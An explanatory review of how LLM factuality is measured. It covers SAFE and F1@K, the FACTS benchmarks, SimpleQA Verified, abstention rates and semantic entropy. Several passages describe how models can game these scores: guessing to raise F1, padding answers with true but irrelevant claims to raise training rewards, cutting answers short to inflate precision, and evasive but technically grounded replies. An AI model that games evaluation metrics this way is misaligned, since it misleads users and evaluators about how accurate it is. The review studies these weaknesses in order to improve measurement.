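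Next, the model judges whether each statement is relevant to the prompt, and SAFE leaves irrelevant ones out of the score. For each remaining statement, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, running five searches by default. It then reasons through all the results and labels the statement supported or not supported.

"Not supported" covers claims that the search results contradict and claims that they don't settle. The second kind can be far more common. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results, and the annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A low score may therefore mean that a model makes things up, or that it mentions true things that are hard to find.

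### What the choice of K does

If the score were simply the share of supported statements, a model could get full marks by stating one safe fact. Wei and colleagues therefore combined that share, called precision, with a measure of how much the answer contains, called recall. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported statements,

precision P = S/(S + N), recall R = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

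The score is zero if none of the answer's facts are supported. Measuring true recall would require a list of every fact a good answer should include, and no such list exists. The score instead uses K, the number of supported facts at which an answer counts as complete.

If an answer has 40 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 64, precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and recall is 40/64, or 0.625. The score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 divided by 1.425, which is about 0.70.

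Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64, the median number of facts in the models' answers, and K = 178, the maximum. The choice of K can reverse the ranking of two answers. The table compares the same answer with a shorter one that contains 20 supported facts and no errors.

| K | 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 20 supported, none unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
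| 178 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The two answers tie when K is 25. The shorter one better suits someone who wants a quick, reliable answer, though someone who wants a thorough briefing might prefer the longer one despite its errors.

K also affects whether guessing is worthwhile. Until an answer has K supported facts, the formula simplifies to 2S/(S + N + K). Adding a statement then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The longer answer in the table, with K at 64, gains from any guess with a better than 35% chance. Kalai and colleagues criticised the same kind of incentive in short-answer tests. Once an answer has K supported facts, further guesses can't improve recall, and unsupported ones lower precision.

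Longer answers tend to be less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Early errors did not seem to cause later ones, since planting a mistake in the first sentence barely affected the rest. Precision fell further when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, which suggests it was running out of facts it knew well. A high K rewards a model for going on to facts it knows less well.

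Using one K for every question is also crude. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that it can overstate how well an answer covers a simple question and understate how well an answer covers a complex one. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of task to the median number of claims in the models' answers, but that median depends on which models are compared. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that changing the group of models could shift an answer's F1@K by more than 0.1 even though the answer itself stayed the same.

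### The claim of superhuman rating

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with people by running it on biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had already labelled. SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues then researched a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with full access to the internet, and judged SAFE to be right in 76 of them. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the human annotators. The first version of the paper concluded that language-model agents could achieve "superhuman rating performance".

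Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. VentureBeat reported that he compared this to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. In a later version of the paper, Wei and colleagues dropped the word and wrote that such agents "can outperform crowdsourced human annotators".

The annotators were better qualified than Marcus suggested. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, paid them $15 to $25 an hour and gave them a two-hour qualification test. When two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model had written it. But they worked quickly, at $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. By contrast, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026)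 had three professional annotators check each claim from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim. Wei and colleagues did not compare SAFE with that kind of checking.

A more serious problem is that the freelancers were told to label a fact as supported only if English Wikipedia supported it, whereas SAFE and the authors who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. For example, Wikipedia did not mention the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, but Google Books did. An annotator who followed the instructions and labelled the title "not supported" would have been judged wrong, and SAFE right.

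It is hard to tell how much this mattered. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported facts about little-known people and found that other websites supported three of them. Even if half of all facts had been labelled unsupported, that rate would explain only about 5 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. But 30 facts is a small sample, and a later automated check by Amatya and colleagues found a much larger gap. Passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two-fifths of the claims that a web search supported.

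In a fairer test of SAFE's accuracy, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full web access check 786 facts from biographies. SAFE matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Wei and colleagues' figures would put its accuracy at 93% if SAFE and the freelancers were right whenever they agreed, but the lower result suggests that assumption was probably too generous. In Zhao and colleagues' test, SAFE cost $0.49 per answer and took 28 minutes without parallel processing. That is about eight times cheaper than the freelancers' $4, rather than 20 times, though the two tests used different answers.

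OpenAI later validated a grader in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access agreed with people on 75% of the claims it had extracted from ChatGPT's answers. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the people. In both cases, the rater's developers decided which judgments were right. Checking only the disagreements also misses any errors that the rater and the people share.

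### Where the checking goes wrong

Some of SAFE's mistakes start when it splits an answer into separate statements. Liu and colleagues examined 451 statements that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of those had lost a condition. One answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewellery. SAFE left out the condition, so the extracted statement read as an unconditional forecast.

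SAFE can also count the same information several times. From a description of Longwood House, it extracted separate statements that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each statement counts towards F1@K. Song and colleagues wrote a different extraction method that takes only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context. Annotators preferred SAFE's statements in only 26 of 360 judgements, but the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check because of its cost, and it might have removed some of the trivial statements.

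In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the splitting. Their program checks simple sentences whole and examines the connections between a sentence's parts only if its structure is complicated. On average, it outperformed the earlier methods they tested.

Researchers disagree about the relevance check, which filters out off-topic claims. Song and colleagues found that it removed claims worth checking, and Zhao and colleagues dropped it because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. But Amatya and colleagues found true but off-topic claims in about two-fifths of long answers. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were actually irrelevant, while 99% of those it kept were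 relevant. Without a filter, a model can raise its score by padding its answers with true but off-topic claims.

Searching also causes errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the short extracts in Google's results often lacked context, and that SAFE's five searches returned many duplicates. Their alternative checks a Wikipedia page first and makes one Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. It agreed with their annotators 89% of the time, at about a seventh of SAFE's cost.

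These raters seem more likely to reject a good claim than to accept a bad one. Two researchers on the Amatya study labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of Song and colleagues' rater. Where the two agreed, the rater was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the same rates applied to the answer rated as having 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts, about 42 of its 50 facts would actually be supported, and its precision would be 0.85 rather than 0.80.

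The choice of sources can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of models changed. *FactAlign* (2024), however, reported very little change after replacing SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia search tool, perhaps because that tool could find more than one article.

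A search also can't correct a falsehood if the pages it finds repeat it. Google's 2024 advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article, and a rater that found only that article could have marked the advice as supported. Niwa and colleagues argue that evaluators should therefore decide in advance which sources to trust. For a Japanese benchmark, they allowed 1,397 web domains, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded blogs, as well as fact-checking sites that might give the rater the verdict. They also fixed the date on which each claim had to be true, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change.

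Niwa and colleagues' results also show a weakness in counting every fact equally. Only a quarter of their claims directly answered the question, and all six models they tested checked those claims less accurately than the supplementary ones. One answer wrongly stated that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, then correctly gave the number to call. Someone who believed the first statement might not call, but F1@K would give both statements the same weight.

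An answer can mislead even if every fact in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that they implied a different story. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it appears to have provoked the violence. The researchers tested whether automatic raters scored the true version higher than the rearranged one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, and FActScore succeeded 50.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini did better when it read the whole text at once, but reached only 64.2%. The researchers did not test SAFE, which, like FActScore, checks each fact separately.

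### Raters as graders and as rewards

Automated judges are now common, and Google DeepMind uses them in its FACTS benchmarks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adapted SAFE to medical and legal cases for experiments on scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge work they could not judge on their own.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact's prompts, with its o3 model as the grader. The grader listed the relevant claims in each answer and looked them up on the web in batches of ten. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version, when it could also browse, had an error rate of 0.7% on questions about concepts and 0.8% on questions about objects. Rates this low are sensitive to the grader's own mistakes. A grader that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would give a flawless model an error rate of 1%, higher than either figure. A grader that missed half of the errors would halve the reported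 rate. And if the model and the grader both rely on the same mistaken web page, the error isn't counted.

Researchers have also used such raters to train models by rewarding answers whose facts pass the check. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for making models more factual, three of which score claims extracted from long answers. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and compared the results with the original model. None produced a substantial gain. One method significantly raised the relevance-filtered F1@K on biographies, but only by 0.017. The same method gave a higher reward to biographies that contained more true but irrelevant claims, so a model could increase its reward by adding them. Another method raised precision by cutting biographies to about one sentence. The training runs were smaller than those in the original papers, and larger ones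 might do better.

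## The FACTS and SimpleQA Verified benchmarks

A checker that searches the web, such as the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, can misjudge a claim because it finds the wrong page. In most of the benchmarks that Google DeepMind and Google Research have published since late 2024, the researchers instead supply a document or fix the correct answer in advance. They still have to choose the questions and the graders, and decide how to score a response of "I don't know".

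### Answering from a long document

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (December 2024) announced a benchmark of the same name with 1,719 tasks. Each task gives a model a document, a request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words). One task supplies a legal analysis of medical marijuana prosecutions and asks what the First Circuit concluded. Contractors wrote the requests, avoiding any that needed creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge. Half the tasks are private so developers can't train on them.

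Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the responses. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

On its own, this check would reward evasive answers. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The company's report would support every word, but the user would learn nothing. The judges therefore also decide whether a response answers the request. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, explain that a response counts as inaccurate on this basis only if all three judges agree that it doesn't, so the rule disqualifies only the worst responses. At launch, disqualification lowered models' average scores by at most three points, but it moved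 Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which scored 83.6%.

The judges make many mistakes. When the researchers compared them with people on about 400 responses, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded ones, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. They wrongly rejected 17%, 11% and 5% of the grounded ones. If those rates held for every model, one whose responses were really grounded 80% of the time would score 73% with GPT-4o as judge, 80% with Claude and 87% with Gemini. The actual spread was similar: GPT-4o's responses to the public tasks scored 72%, 79% and 87% before any disqualifications. In this example the three errors average out almost exactly, but a real gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about four. (The error rates are rough, since only about 13% of the labelled responses were ungrounded.)

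### Four tests and one average

A model that summarises documents faithfully may still be bad at answering from memory. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* added three more tests and a new version of the grounding test.

| Part | Size | Task | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2,104 questions | answer from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Search | 1,884 questions | answer with a web search tool | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
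| Multimodal | 1,522 questions | answer a question about an image | an automated judge with a list of facts written by people |
| Grounding v2 | 1,719 tasks | the same tasks as in 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |

"Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, which store what it learned in training. A typical question in this part asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia has the answers to all the parametric questions. The search questions usually take several steps to answer. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, identified only by their opponents and the events they entered. All models use the same search engine, Brave, so a developer gains nothing from having a better one.

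In the multimodal part, a response must cover the essential facts on the list and contradict nothing. One model's description of a mural was mostly correct but failed because it gave the color of the artist's signature as white instead of black.

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracies, with public and private questions counting equally within each part. At launch Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, and none of the 15 models reached 70%. These were the top three, as Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported them:

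| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro improved greatly on its predecessor at memory and search but did about five points worse at keeping to a supplied document, a decline hidden by the average score. By this measure, the older model was the better choice for someone who mainly wants contracts summarised. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the benchmark's four parts separately.

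Scores on the two versions of the grounding test aren't comparable because the judges and their instructions changed, though the tasks stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on the original test, according to *FACTS Grounding* on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, but it scored 69.9% on version 2.

By March 2026, newer models had taken the lead in parts of the leaderboard. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2%, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.6% and on parametric questions with 78.9%. Those standings predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

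### Repairing SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the set of short questions that Oumi used to test AI Overviews, in 2024. Google said it preferred a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified. Haas, Yona and colleagues made this version by cutting the 4,326 questions to 1,000 (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025).

Many of the original questions came from the same few sources, so the researchers kept only one question per source, which removed 1,231. They removed another 431 that closely resembled others. SimpleQA had, for example, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut 809 more because these relied on websites that restrict AI developers' use of their pages, and 637 to balance the topics and types of answer. They removed only 145 because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. Finally, they dropped 73 that were easy for all the leading models.

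The researchers also corrected some answers and set a tolerance for numbers. The original grader marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers had served in 2019, because the reference answer was 8,282. The new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Models did about as well on the new set as on the old, because the researchers had removed faulty questions but also favoured hard ones.

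Models with web search answer nearly every question correctly, so SimpleQA Verified is useful only for measuring memory. OpenAI's paper on the original SimpleQA, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), also left open whether better short answers lead to better long ones.

A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by naming every possibility. If a model attempts T of N questions and gets C right, its accuracy is C/N and its accuracy on attempted questions is C/T. The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

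F1 = 2C/(N + T).

As with F1@K, another guess helps if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led at launch with an F1 of 55.6%, would gain from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. This discourages wild guesses, but much less than a one-point deduction for errors, under which a guess needs a better than 50% chance to be worthwhile.

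Two models with almost the same F1 show how little the score penalises errors:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% | −41.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The FACTS suite is even more lenient toward wrong answers, because its headline figure is plain accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues criticised for rewarding guessing. On the parametric questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave about one more right answer than GPT-5 and about ten more wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report F1 as a secondary figure.

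### How willing models are to guess

Epoch AI's page *SimpleQA Verified* describes the opposite approach, which the research institute uses in its own runs of the test. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has pushed every model to guess by telling it that the questions are "a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for being wrong. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested with the instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A sentence or two in the prompt can therefore change how often a model abstains without changing what it has learned.

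The AA-Omniscience test, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. It reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Together, the two figures show roughly how many questions out of a hundred a model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer. The September results are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the October results are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

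| Model | Test | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 15% | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

(Opus 5.5's accuracy is worked out from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48, assuming that the overall score is right answers minus wrong ones. The other models' figures fit that formula.)

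In September, GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly, while Argon made fewer than half as many errors. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. Argon would score higher than Astra if the penalty for an error were more than about 1.1 points, and much higher if it were three. Which model is better therefore depends on the use. A novelist looking for period detail might prefer Astra for its extra answers, while a pharmacist would surely prefer Argon because it more often leaves a question unanswered than gets it wrong.

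The Gemini 4 models decline more questions than Google's earlier models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 99% of SimpleQA Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly more likely to decline questions. Argon was also five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on AA-Omniscience, perhaps partly because it declined questions it would have guessed correctly. Google was offering both Gemini 4 models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them.

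A hallucination rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month, after Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones, and rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong. The September and October rows therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that answers wrongly or abstains may still have learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. Google Research presented the results in August 2026.

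The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored, or "encoded", a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer, usually about a hundred words, and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether the model knew the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played first, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

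The models answered each question eight times. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either of the tasks with the passage, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on all four of the other questions. They ran those four both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out an answer it hadn't stored.

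*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a Google Research paper, reports that the strongest of the 13 models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Within Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

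Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-read. Models also had more trouble when a question reversed the order in the source, for example by giving the club and asking for the band. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

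Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 93% chance of passing each test, whether or not it saw the passage, and the results were independent. It would then "encode" 99.5% of facts but "know" only 75%. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact will often pass the others, so the effect should be smaller, but the headline figures still overstate how many facts models store but cannot reliably recall. The passage may also help a model to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

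The results with thinking are better evidence. In models designed for it, thinking led to correct answers for 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and for no more than 20% of those it had not encoded. Such a difference would be less likely if the passage had merely made guessing easier. Deduction could explain some of the difference, but each fact needed only one step, so Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

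If they are right, developers may gain more accuracy from better retrieval than from larger models, at least for the sort of fact found in Wikipedia. The study also makes it harder to say what a model believes. A model might complete the engineer's report with the right year for a bridge, 1931, and still answer 1934 when a visitor asks. It would be giving a false answer while holding the correct one, but nothing about the case suggests a lie. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what researchers call latent knowledge may likewise appear in one context and not in another.

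Google DeepMind found that models were unreliable even on very easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, a test it released in November 2026. The test asks each question many times and gives a model credit only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit on 92.4% of the groups of questions. When one right answer per question was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%, so nearly all their failures were on questions they could sometimes answer.

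### When the examiner is also a contestant

Gemini models ranked first on FACTS Grounding, SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite when Google launched each of them. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* warned readers to be sceptical of rankings in which the company running the benchmark also competes. Google also owns Kaggle, the data-science platform that runs the FACTS leaderboard and keeps the private questions.

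Favouritism by the judges is the easiest problem to check. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because they found that models scored their own responses about 3% higher on average. Without the Gemini judge, the two Gemini Flash models still have the highest 2024 averages, at about 81% each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. GPT-4o's scores as a judge were higher for both Flash models than for itself.

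Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only grader of the FACTS suite's parametric questions. When Cheng and colleagues added o3 and Grok 4 as graders, the ranking of models stayed the same. Graders also have less opportunity to favour a model when they only compare a short answer with a reference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded SimpleQA Verified, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked first.

The choice of questions is harder to check, and it doesn't always favor Google. For the parametric part, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for a provisional answer to each question, and the researchers kept only questions where Wikipedia supported that answer. This could have removed questions on subjects Gemini handles badly. For the search part, they discarded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably made the test harder for Gemini than for its rivals.

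In making SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This puts those models, and probably closely related models, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o and two Claude 4 models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on both.

A scoring rule can also favour the company that chose it. Scoring by accuracy alone favours models that rarely decline to answer, and Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the parametric questions, compared with 29.9% for Claude Opus 4.1. But Gemini 3 Pro also led on F1, with 77.0% against 60.9% for Grok 4, the best model from another company.

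Later results don't suggest a large home advantage either. OpenAI models have since led both the grounding test and Humanity's First Exam, where Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on AA-Omniscience, which Google doesn't control. The SimpleQA Verified questions are public, so Epoch AI can rerun the benchmark, but outside researchers can't rerun the private half of the FACTS suite.

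## Semantic entropy: detecting answers a model makes up

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question conflict. When the question has one right answer, at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong, and a program can detect the conflict without a search engine or a reference answer.

The best-known account of semantic entropy is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that June. All four authors (Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal) listed one affiliation, the OATML machine-learning group in the University of Oxford's computer science department. The link to Google DeepMind is Farquhar, whom Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) described as a senior research fellow at Oxford who was "also now a senior research scientist at Google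 DeepMind". Gal was also research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The method targets confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers distinguish confabulations from errors learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think calling all of these "hallucination" is unhelpful because they have different causes.

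### From ten answers to one number

The program first asks the model the same question ten times at temperature 1, a setting that lets the answers vary. It also takes one answer at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and the researchers grade that answer.

Next, the program groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", though the word alone entails nothing about France. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The main tests used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

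The entropy of the groups is then

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in a group, after adjusting for their length, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. A "discrete" version simply uses the share of the answers in each group, so it also works on a system that reveals only its text.

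Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The discrete version gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the model words one answer in ten different ways, there is a single group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. Entropy over the exact strings would treat them as ten different answers and give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest value possible. It would raise an alarm about a model that knew the answer perfectly well.

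Sorting answers by meaning takes judgement. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. In another case it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

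### How well it predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school arithmetic. The models answered in a sentence, without source passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

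The researchers compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy measures variation in the wording of the answers rather than their meaning. P(True) prompts the model with up to 20 solved examples and its own sampled answers, then has it judge whether its best answer is true. Embedding regression trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model answered correctly.

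| Method | Needs examples marked right or wrong? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.790 |
| P(True) | yes, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | no | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | yes, for training | 0.687 |

AUROC is the probability that a method assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Axios reported that the method identified confabulations "about 79% of the time", but an AUROC of 0.79 doesn't mean that. The share of errors the method would catch depends on how many right answers the user is willing to reject. The test also covered all wrong answers, including those that weren't arbitrary and so weren't confabulations.

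For that reason the authors regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations specifically. They also infer that confabulations accounted for much of the models' error, because embedding regression did worse even though it can in principle detect other kinds of mistake too. That inference is weaker, because embedding regression had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have been a poor detector.

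Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the authors thought it might become more competitive for very capable, honest models.

Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, raised another objection in a commentary for *Nature*. One language model wrote the answers, a second sorted them and a third graded the result. Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* quoted her as saying that this "does seem circular, and might be biased". The authors did check both the sorting and the grading against human judgements. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, which covers an earlier version of the method, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the sorting right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Errors at that rate add noise, but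 they seem unlikely to account for a nine-point lead.

### Biographies

A paragraph is harder to test than a sentence, because a model that writes it again may cover different facts, such as someone's family instead of their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the entropy of those three answers and the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

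This method beat both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. The main source of error was the invented questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

Unlike the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, semantic entropy needs no outside source, so it can work where nothing useful is online. But it can't identify the right answer, and it requires the model to generate eighteen new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in this set.

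### The cost, and a cheaper substitute

In a blog post with the same title as the *Nature* paper, OATML (2024) estimated that, for single questions, the method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer. Most of that is used to generate the extra answers. Sorting ten answers takes 45 comparisons if they all differ and nine if they all agree.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), from the same Oxford group, soon found a way to avoid the repeated sampling by using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, labelled each one high or low, and trained the probe to predict the label from the activations behind a single answer. This didn't require knowing the correct answers. The trained probe adds almost no computation, and it worked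 nearly as well on activations from before the model began its answer, so a system could decline a question without attempting it.

In one test the researchers gave a small Llama 2 model a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

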